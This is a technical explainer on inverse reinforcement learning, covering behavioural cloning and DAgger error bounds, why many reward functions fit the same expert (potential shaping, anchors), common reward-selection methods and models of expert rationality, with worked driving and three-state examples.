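# Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations, and the Choice Between Learning a General Reward and Assuming a Task-Specific One

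## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what an expert was trying to achieve from a record of what the expert did, such as two minutes of driving. The output is a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for the behaviour that collects the highest total reward. IRL is attractive when people can show good behaviour more easily than they can score it. Many systems instead assume a simple reward for a single task, such as a point when a robot arm reaches its target or when a program passes its tests.

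### Driving as a decision problem

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its main example, which can also illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the car's lane and the gap to the nearest vehicle. An *action* is a choice the driver can make. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the car moves at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the traffic around it, and the driver has five actions: steer into one of three lanes, or leave the road on the left or the right. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how somebody drives.

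The *reward function* $R$ attaches a number to each state, perhaps a large negative one for a collision and a small positive one for the right-hand lane. Adding up the rewards along a drive gives the *return*, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now. The *value* of a policy, $V^\pi$, is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. States, actions, dynamics, discount and reward make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

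IRL deletes the reward from that model and puts demonstrations in its place. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as follows: given the decision process without its reward, and a set of recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions, find the reward that best explains the record. If the expert drives optimally, "explains" has an exact meaning. Under the inferred reward, the expert's policy $\pi_E$ must do at least as well as every alternative, from every state:

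$$V^{\pi_E}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and all } s.$$

Many rewards meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so every practical method needs some further rule for choosing among them.

### Why anyone wanted the reward

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, he was partly interested in computational models of human and animal behaviour, where the reward is hard to write down. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms from it. They wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning to acquire skills from a demonstrator and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

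Abbeel and Ng addressed the first use. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, a mild preference for the middle lane and a dislike of frequent lane changes. A reward function has to give each of these an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the reward for driving well. In their experience, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the robot behaved as desired, and they considered this a serious barrier to using reinforcement learning.

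The policy is what drives the car, so extracting a reward from the demonstrations needs a separate justification. Abbeel and Ng appealed to the whole field's presupposition that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Their own experiments give some support to the claim that rewards are succinct. They built grid worlds of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had a fixed reward, which was zero in most regions. A table of the expert's policy needs an entry for each of the 16,384 cells, while the reward needs only 64 numbers. The algorithm that inferred the reward came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A rule that copied the expert's action in every cell it had seen and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The comparison favours IRL, though, because the experimenters told the algorithm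 where the regions were, and the true reward was constant within each one.

The more ambitious claim is that a learned reward transfers to new environments. Arora and Doshi credit this claim to Russell and explain that a small change in the environment, such as noisier steering, can make a learned policy useless, while the preferences behind the policy stay the same and can be optimised again. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. If the robot has only memorised the expert's turns, it can't tell which way to go at a junction the expert never visited, but if it has learned a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through that junction. The argument holds only if the inferred preference is the expert's real one.

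### Copying the actions instead

*Behavioural cloning* is a more direct method if all one needs is a car that drives like the expert. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from each recorded state. It needs no reward, no model of the dynamics and no practice on the road. Supervised fine-tuning of language models works the same way. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action, and the model learns to imitate responses that an expert wrote.

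Recordings of a good driver contain only the situations a good driver gets into. A cloned policy that drifts towards the edge of the road has no example of how to come back, so it is more likely to err again and drift further. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such errors compound and derived a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

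The arithmetic is short. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states the expert visits. Along the expert's route one should expect about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes. In the worst case a single mistake puts the car somewhere the data never covered, and it pays the full cost at every remaining step, up to $T$ in all. Multiplying the two gives the bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state for the expected total cost $J$:

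$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

For an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 0.01 × 100² = 100. This bound guarantees nothing, because 100 steps that cost at most 1 each can never cost more than 100 in total. Actual losses can also be large. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to use its own previous prediction instead. At an error rate of 0.01, the formula for that example gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

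Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is a form of on-policy training, which means training on behaviour that the current policy itself produces. It starts with a cloned policy and lets it drive. The expert then labels every state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds the data include the verge and the way back from it. The bound becomes, up to a constant,

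$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$ the same figures give 0.01 × 100 = 1.

A hundredfold gap somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. DAgger's $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on states the learner visits, which may be harder to reduce to 0.01 than the error rate on states the expert visits. $u$ is small only where an expert could recover from the mistake. If one wrong turn takes the car off a bridge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the two bounds coincide. DAgger also needs an expert available to label thousands of odd situations, so old recordings alone are not enough.

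Later theory has changed this comparison more than once. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert while it learns. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) then showed that plain cloning can avoid it under certain assumptions. If the expert is deterministic, the learner uses one policy for every time step, and the learner's class of policies contains the expert's, then cloning with the logarithmic loss (which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability) has a bound on its shortfall from the expert that grows only linearly with the length of the task. The quadratic growth returns when the learner must fit a separate policy for each step. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the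 clone's shortfall, with rewards rescaled for length, did not increase with episode length.

The error can be worse for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) showed that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the dynamics are stable, though expert data that cover the surrounding states well prevent this. The comparison of 100 against 1 is therefore between worst cases, and how a particular clone performs depends a good deal on the task and the data.

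IRL avoids part of this difficulty because, once the learner has a reward, it trains in the environment or a simulator and encounters the states that its own mistakes lead to. However, this requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, usually many times, whereas cloning requires only supervised learning.

### Imitating the expert and learning what the expert wants

So far, "recovering the reward" has referred to two different goals. The first is to imitate the expert. The learner should perform as well as the expert on the demonstrated task, and any reward that produces the expert's behaviour is good enough. The second is to learn what the expert wants, which requires the correct reward.

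Abbeel and Ng's guarantee belongs to imitation, and their proof shows how little it needs the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with one feature for a collision, one for each lane and so on. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's (here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, no longer an error rate). For every weight vector of length at most 1,

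$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \le \|w\| \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The expert's true weights are among those vectors, so the learner performs within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under the expert's true reward without identifying that reward.

The driving experiment shows both ambitions. One of the researchers drove the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. In the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, the expert spent 60 percent of the time in that lane, and so did the learned policy. The inferred weights also looked sensible, with a negative weight on collisions and a higher weight on the right lane than on the other two. In the style that hits as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was strongly positive. But in a fifth style, which kept to the middle lane and ignored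 all other traffic, the collision weight was slightly above zero, which would mean that the driver slightly preferred to crash. This is harmless for imitation, but it would slightly mislead someone who read the weights as a description of the driver. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory gives no guarantee about the weights.

A wrong reward does more harm when the learner has to act in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Suppose a commuter always keeps right because the exit is on the right. A learner that infers a preference for the right-hand lane will reproduce the commute perfectly but miss the exit on a road where it is on the left. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts from the more demanding aim of learning the reward the person actually has. It models a person and a robot who both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows that reward at the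 start. It presents this model as a formal statement of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a human's. Ng and Russell's second use, discovering what a natural system optimises, is equally demanding, because a reward that merely reproduces an animal's foraging tells a biologist little about what the animal is trying to achieve.

### The fixed reward, and how to compare

The alternative is to write the reward before training and keep it fixed. Such a *task-specific reward* measures success at one task, not anyone's wider preferences. Arora and Doshi sketch one for a car merging onto a busy freeway. The car gets plus 1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the car beside it near the junction, and minus 1 for an action that does the reverse. This covers one part of a good merge but leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, so the designer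 has to adjust it. They grant that a rough reward is enough in many domains. Gammelli and colleagues add that reinforcement learning may be the better choice where an agent can practice easily, such as in a good simulator.

Three properties decide between the routes, and each needs a definition that an experiment can apply.

*Generality* is how widely the result applies. Experimenters can measure it by changing the starting states, the dynamics or the task, and recording how far the learner's value falls short of the expert's. Arora and Doshi explain why they should compare values rather than reward functions or policies. Reward functions that look different can lead to the same behaviour, because rescaling a reward by a positive factor or adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy. Similarly, a difference between policies in a single state can lead to very different results if that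 is the state where the car must brake. Computing the shortfall requires the true reward, so the measure works only in tests where the experimenter has set one. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) instead give the agent a series of tasks on a person's behalf and count those on which its choices surprise the person by being worse than the person's own.

*Stability* is how reliably training converges. To measure it, researchers can run the same method with many random seeds and report what share of runs reach a set level of performance, how widely the final results vary, and whether performance holds up if training continues. Foster and colleagues remark that imitation by supervised learning often trains much more stably than reinforcement learning. Both IRL and methods with a fixed reward normally include reinforcement learning, so neither automatically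 has that advantage.

*Scalability* is how cost grows with the size of the problem, and cost here means demonstrations, practice in the environment and computation, which need separate accounts. Abbeel and Ng's result shows why. With $k$ features, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a permitted chance of failure $\delta$, their method needs no more than about

$$\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

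demonstrations. Doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles this figure, halving the tolerance quadruples it, and the number of states does not enter at all. Computation is another matter, since every round of the method also solves a complete reinforcement learning problem, and that does get harder as the states multiply.

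## Why one expert's behaviour fits many reward functions

Even if a researcher knows the exact probability of every action an expert might take in every state, part of the expert's reward function remains unknown. The problem predates inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control. Later work has established which part of the reward the behaviour determines for the standard models of an expert.

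### The feasible reward set

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the expert's observed policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for membership in a few lines, assuming like *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward depends only on the state. The value of an action is the reward of the current state plus the discounted value of the states the action leads to. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the expert picks, so it drops out of the comparison. The expert's action is therefore optimal exactly when it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action $a$ leads to:

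$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_E(s))\, V^{\pi_E}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi_E}(s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $P$ stands for the dynamics. Values are sums of rewards, so doubling a reward function doubles both sides, and adding two feasible reward functions together gives another feasible one. Geometrically, the set is a cone that spreads out from zero. The all-zero reward always sits at the tip, since it makes both sides 0, and any other constant reward also makes every policy optimal.

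Excluding these degenerate cases doesn't help much. If the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, it can assign 1 to whatever action the expert takes in each state and 0 to any other. The expert's policy is then optimal because it earns the maximum reward at every step. Cao and colleagues mention rewards of this kind. Applied to a driver, such a reward only restates when the driver changes lanes, without explaining why.

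### Potential shaping

A perfectly optimal expert never takes an inferior action, so the demonstrations contain no information about how inferior it is. Most IRL algorithms instead assume some form of *noisy optimality*, in which the expert takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. In the most common version,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}.$$

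Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing as the expert would, and the expectation is over the next state $s'$. The number $\lambda$ sets how noisy the expert's choices are. The expert nearly always takes the best action when $\lambda$ is close to zero, and chooses almost at random when it is very large.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that two research communities arrived at this model separately. In the machine learning version, the expert receives a bonus for acting unpredictably. In dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, the expert always takes the best action, but the payoffs include random shocks that only the expert can see. With a suitable distribution for the shocks, the two versions predict the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

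Now take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$\tilde R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')].$$

This change is called *potential shaping*, and $\Phi$ is the potential. It works like a loan. The expert receives $\Phi(s)$ for acting in state $s$ and pays back the potential of the next state, discounted by one step. Kang's proof that the noisy expert's policy stays the same begins with a guess, namely that every action value at $s$ goes up by exactly $\Phi(s)$. If so, $V(s')$ also goes up by $\Phi(s')$, because adding a constant to every term inside the log-sum adds the same constant to the result. Substituting this into the equation for the action value gives

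$$R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') + \Phi(s')] = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s).$$

The two terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel, so the guess satisfies the equation. It is also the only solution, because each application of the equation shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor $\gamma$. The policy depends on $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and $Q$ and $V$ have both risen by $\Phi(s)$, so every probability is unchanged.

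In a small example, an expert moves along a line of three states, A, B and the goal G, where the task ends. In A and B the expert can go right or stay. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for going right at B. If $\Phi$ is 5 at B and zero at A and G, going right at A earns $0 + 0 - 0.9 \times 5 = -4.5$ instead of 0, and going right at B earns $1 + 5 - 0 = 6$ instead of 1. The table shows the values for an expert who acts optimally, without noise.

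| Action | Original reward | Original value | Shaped reward | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at A | 0 | 0.9 | −4.5 | 0.9 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right at B | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

Going right is the best action in both states under either reward. Shaping raises both action values at B by 5 and leaves both at A unchanged, so the gaps of 0.1 and 0.09 between right and stay do not change. A noisy expert with $\lambda = 0.1$ goes right 65 percent of the time at B and 63 percent of the time at A under both rewards. Yet anyone who read the shaped reward as a description of the expert would conclude that the expert strongly dislikes leaving A.

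Other potentials are more troublesome because they give rewards that look reasonable. If $\Phi$ is $-10/9$ at A and B and zero at G, all four rewards become $-1/9$. The original reward describes an expert who wants to reach the goal and doesn't mind the journey, while the new one describes an expert who gets nothing from the goal and dislikes every step before it. The two experts behave identically here, including how often they make mistakes.

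### Every reward that fits

Shaping is also the only ambiguity in this model, as long as the reward depends on nothing beyond the state and the action. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for dynamic discrete choice, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it in the language of IRL. It follows from taking the logarithm of the policy formula and rearranging:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

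If two rewards produce the same policy, each satisfies this equation with its own value function, $V_1$ or $V_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the policy term and shows that the rewards differ only by shaping with the potential $\Phi = V_1 - V_2$. Cao and colleagues prove that for any observed policy and any function $V$, exactly one reward has that policy as its noisy optimum and $V$ as its value function, so the demonstrations place no restriction on $V$.

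Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy provides only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 remain free, one for each state. The proof assumes that the researcher knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise level, and the ambiguity grows if any of these is also unknown. Cao and colleagues worked with finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended the identifiability results to general spaces, including continuous ones such as steering angles.

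Choosing $V = 0$ everywhere gives the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the logarithm of the expert's policy scaled by $\lambda$. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a trivial estimator that fits the behaviour perfectly. A researcher could obtain it by cloning the expert's policy and taking logarithms, so a perfect fit to the demonstrations is no evidence that an algorithm has identified what the expert wants.

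Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can shrink the set. Kang gives the condition under which this determines the reward up to a constant: no non-constant potential may add the same amount to every action's reward within each state. The A–B–G environment meets this condition. But the only state-based reward that fits the expert there is a penalty of 1/9 per step, so an algorithm with this restriction would report it as the unique answer even if the expert's true reward was 1 for going right at B.

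### Scale, next states and other kinds of data

Rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy, so an optimal expert's demonstrations contain no information about scale. Scale does affect how a noisy expert behaves. If the reward for going right at B were 2 instead of 1, with $\lambda$ still at 0.1, the expert would go right about 87 percent of the time instead of 65. But halving $\lambda$ would have the same effect, so we can infer the scale only if we know the noise level.

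The reward is also ambiguous when it can depend on where an action leads. Suppose that braking on an icy road is equally likely to stop a car or send it into a skid. A reward of 2 for the stop and 0 for the skid has the same average as a reward of 1 for both, and the decision to brake depends only on the average. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this redistribution over next states. The term also includes arbitrary changes to the rewards for transitions that never happen under the given dynamics.

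Even more reward functions fit an optimal expert's behaviour. One can pick a new value for every state, then choose any rewards that make the expert's actions reach those values exactly and all other actions fall short by any amount. In the example, staying at A could have a reward of −100 without changing an optimal expert's behaviour, while a noisy expert would almost never stay there.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what each of several kinds of data leaves undetermined about the reward function, even with unlimited data. Besides demonstrations, they considered comparisons, in which a person sees two recorded behaviours and picks the better one.

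| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that shows every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A noisily optimal policy | Shaping, and redistribution over next states |
| Recordings of a noisily optimal expert | The same, plus rewards for transitions that the expert can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole recordings | Shaping with one potential shared by all starting states, plus rewards for unreachable transitions |
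| Choices between gambles over whole recordings | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole recordings, plus positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

The surprisingly strong result in the last row relies on comparing a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. In the assumed noise model, the odds that the person prefers the step are $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the step's reward and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is, so the reward can be calculated directly from how often the person prefers the step. A person who never made a mistake would reveal less, because their answers would show only which of two fragments is better, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues stress how much this result depends on the exact form of the noise and on asking every question many times. It would be risky to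 rely on it with real people.

Combining two kinds of data helps if each resolves some ambiguity about the reward that the other leaves. In a fixed environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, and Skalse and colleagues suggest adding data from other environments. Cao and colleagues prove that data from two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

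Giving the expert a fixed number of steps can also help identify the reward, if the reward doesn't change over time and the researcher knows the value of the final state. In the last step, the immediate reward is then the only unknown affecting the expert's choices, and the researcher can work backwards from there to separate immediate from future reward. Cao and colleagues extended a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues to show when this determines the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, it does so if the expert can stay put in the starting state, can reach every state within $d$ steps, and has at least $d+1$ steps available. The method needs many recordings that run to the last step, because the expert's policy is different at every step.

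### When the ambiguity does no harm

None of this matters to someone who only wants a good policy for the same environment and has the right model of a noisy expert. Consider what shaping adds to the return of a complete run. The repayment at each step cancels the potential received at the next one:

$$\Phi(s_0) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\big(\Phi(s_1) - \gamma\Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = \Phi(s_0).$$

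The total that shaping adds depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control, so shaping raises or lowers every policy's value by the same amount. In the example, an expert who goes right at A and then stays at B for ever has a return of zero under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, the same expert receives $-4.5$ on the first step and 0.5 on every later step. The later rewards are worth $0.9 \times 0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 4.5$, so the return is again zero. Redistributing reward over next states does not change any policy's value.

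Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling. Rewards that fit the same noisily optimal expert can differ only by shaping and redistribution, so each of them ranks all policies correctly. This guarantee holds for the dynamics and discount factor under which the expert acted. It requires the expert to follow the assumed model, which Skalse and Abate consider unrealistic for human data. It also assumes the expert's policy is known exactly, but in practice researchers must estimate it from a limited number of demonstrations.

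Demonstrations from an optimal expert provide a weaker guarantee, because they identify the best policies but usually not the order of the rest. If we add a penalty of 1 for staying at A to the original A–B–G reward, going right remains optimal everywhere, and a learner that never leaves A does far worse than one that gets to B and stops there. If the penalty is for staying at B instead, going right is still optimal everywhere, but the learner that stops at B does worse. An optimal expert never stays in either place, so no number of demonstrations can show which failure is worse. This matters because reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, and the reward then has to rank imperfect policies. Skalse and Abate also show that the data can fail to identify even the full set of optimal policies if the expert always takes the same one of two equally good actions.

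The same theory gives a way to compare a learned reward with a true one in a test, even though equivalent rewards can look very different. Skalse and Abate first convert each reward to a standard form that removes shaping and redistribution, then divide it by its size to remove scale, and then measure the distance between them. They prove that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, and that a large distance means a large one.

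### Ways of picking one reward

An algorithm's rule for choosing one reward from the set reflects the designer's assumptions, because the demonstrations fit every candidate equally well.

The earliest rule, *maximum margin*, comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. It chooses the reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best by as much as possible, summed over the states. This excludes the all-zero reward, whose margin is zero. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two additions that make the rule workable. The designer must cap the size of the rewards, because otherwise scaling them up always increases the margin. The designer can also subtract a penalty proportional to the rewards' total size, which pushes most of them to zero.

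In the A–B–G example, with a separate reward for each action in each state and a cap of 1, the plain rule gives +1 for every move to the right and −1 for every stay. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the rewards for moving right disappear and only the −1 for staying remains. Neither result singles out the goal. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that the maximum-margin method is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a Laplacian prior, which means assuming before seeing any data that most rewards are close to zero. The rule is a good one if that is true of the task. Rawat and Rust also report an objection by Ziebart and colleagues that the rule treats the demonstrations as clearly better than every alternative, which poorly describes people who make mistakes.

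*Maximum likelihood* finds the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under the noisy-optimality model. It uses how often the expert takes inferior actions, which the margin rule ignores. But shaping leaves every probability unchanged, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same likelihood. If the reward is an unconstrained table of numbers, the data don't determine which version is returned, and the result depends on details such as the algorithm's starting point.

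If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the designer's list of features determines which reward is learned. In the example, if the only feature is taking the step into G, maximum likelihood gives it a weight of 1. If the only feature is the number of steps taken, its weight is −1/9. Both rewards fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, so either could be mistaken for a discovery about the expert.

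The maximum entropy method selects the most random policy whose feature totals match the expert's. Rawat and Rust show that when features enter the reward linearly, this method leads to the same softmax policy and the same weights as maximum likelihood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a related equivalence for min-max IRL, which seeks the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy when policies receive a bonus for randomness. With unlimited data, min-max IRL has the same solutions as maximum likelihood over the same class of rewards. Switching between these methods may change the amount of computation, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure error in the weights by how much each direction of error affects the fit, so an error that doesn't change behaviour counts as zero.

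Econometricians usually add information about the reward itself. In each state $s$ they name an *anchor action* $a_s$ whose reward they take as known, normally zero. Kang attributes the following result to Magnac and Thesmar: given the expert's policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise level, the anchors determine the whole reward. The proof applies the policy formula to the anchor, which gives $Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$. The anchor pays nothing now, so its value also equals the discounted value of what follows, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_s]$. Setting the two equal gives

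$$V(s) = -\lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_s].$$

$V$ is the only unknown in this equation. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the equation has exactly one solution, by the same shrinking argument as in the shaping proof. The formula $R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ then gives the reward of every other action. The anchors are enough to determine the reward because they supply one number per state, which is as many as the demonstrations leave free.

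The method recovers the original reward in the A–B–G example if staying is the anchor. At B the expert stays 35.2 percent of the time, so $V(B) = -0.1 \log 0.352 + 0.9\,V(B)$, which gives $V(B) \approx 1.04$. The reward for going right at B is then $0.1 \log 0.648 + 1.04 \approx 1$, and the same steps at A give zero. If the researcher wrongly makes going right the anchor, the method instead returns a reward of $-0.1$ for staying at B and $-0.09$ for staying at A. These rewards also fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, so the data cannot reveal the mistake.

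Kang describes the anchor assumption as a normalisation, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are right, but for different purposes. An anchor never prevents the model from fitting a noisy expert, and a wrong one still ranks policies correctly in the environment where the expert acted. But a wrong anchor can mislead anyone who wants to know what the expert values or to predict what the expert would do if circumstances changed, which is most economists' reason for estimating such models.

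The assumption is therefore only as credible as the reason for making it. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the price of a new engine is part of the model's specification. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, where the anchor is to stop reading, which plausibly has zero reward and ends the process. A driver on a motorway has no comparable action, so setting the reward for staying in lane to zero, whatever the traffic, would be a guess.

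## What must be assumed about the expert

A driver who circles a roundabout twice before taking an exit may like roundabouts, or may have missed the sign the first time. The two explanations imply opposite rewards for the extra lap, and a recording of the drive fits both. An IRL algorithm chooses between them using its *behavioural model*, a rule $f$ that turns a reward function into the policy an expert with that reward would follow. The algorithm observes a policy $\pi$ and looks for a reward $\hat R$ such that $f(\hat R) = \pi$. Shaping and the other ambiguities remain even if $f$ is exactly right. A wrong $f$ adds errors that more recordings of the same kind don't remove.

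### Three standard models

Most algorithms use one of three models, which Skalse and Abate (2023) compare in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under *optimality*, the expert takes only actions with the highest value $Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ a \in \arg\max_b Q^*(s,b).$$

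Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the expert takes better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ is zero for an expert who acts at random and very large for one who almost never errs. Under *maximum causal entropy*, the expert chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

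where the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the choice is in each state. This is the noisy expert from the A–B–G example, with $\alpha$ as the noise level $\lambda$.

The two noisy models are easy to confuse, but they predict different behaviour. With $\beta = 10$, a Boltzmann expert goes right at B 73 percent of the time, while a maximum causal entropy expert with the corresponding $\alpha = 0.1$ does so 65 percent of the time. The second expert stays more often because it earns a bonus for unpredictable choices, and staying at B gives it another such choice on the next step. If a researcher knows that going right at B carries the only reward but analyses the second expert with the Boltzmann model, they will infer a reward of about 0.6 instead of 1.

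None of the three models covers systematic errors. Many people dislike risk, and many discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward loses much of its value to them after a short delay but much less with further delay. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention algorithms by Evans and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues that model one or the other of these traits. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people as planners who alternate between searching for a plan and acting on it. Their system can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it.

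With the right model of an expert's irrationality, their mistakes can be evidence of what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't show which one it is. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the reward they prefer.

### Any reward fits if the planner is free

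People have hundreds of biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that these biases and the reward cannot be inferred separately from behaviour alone.

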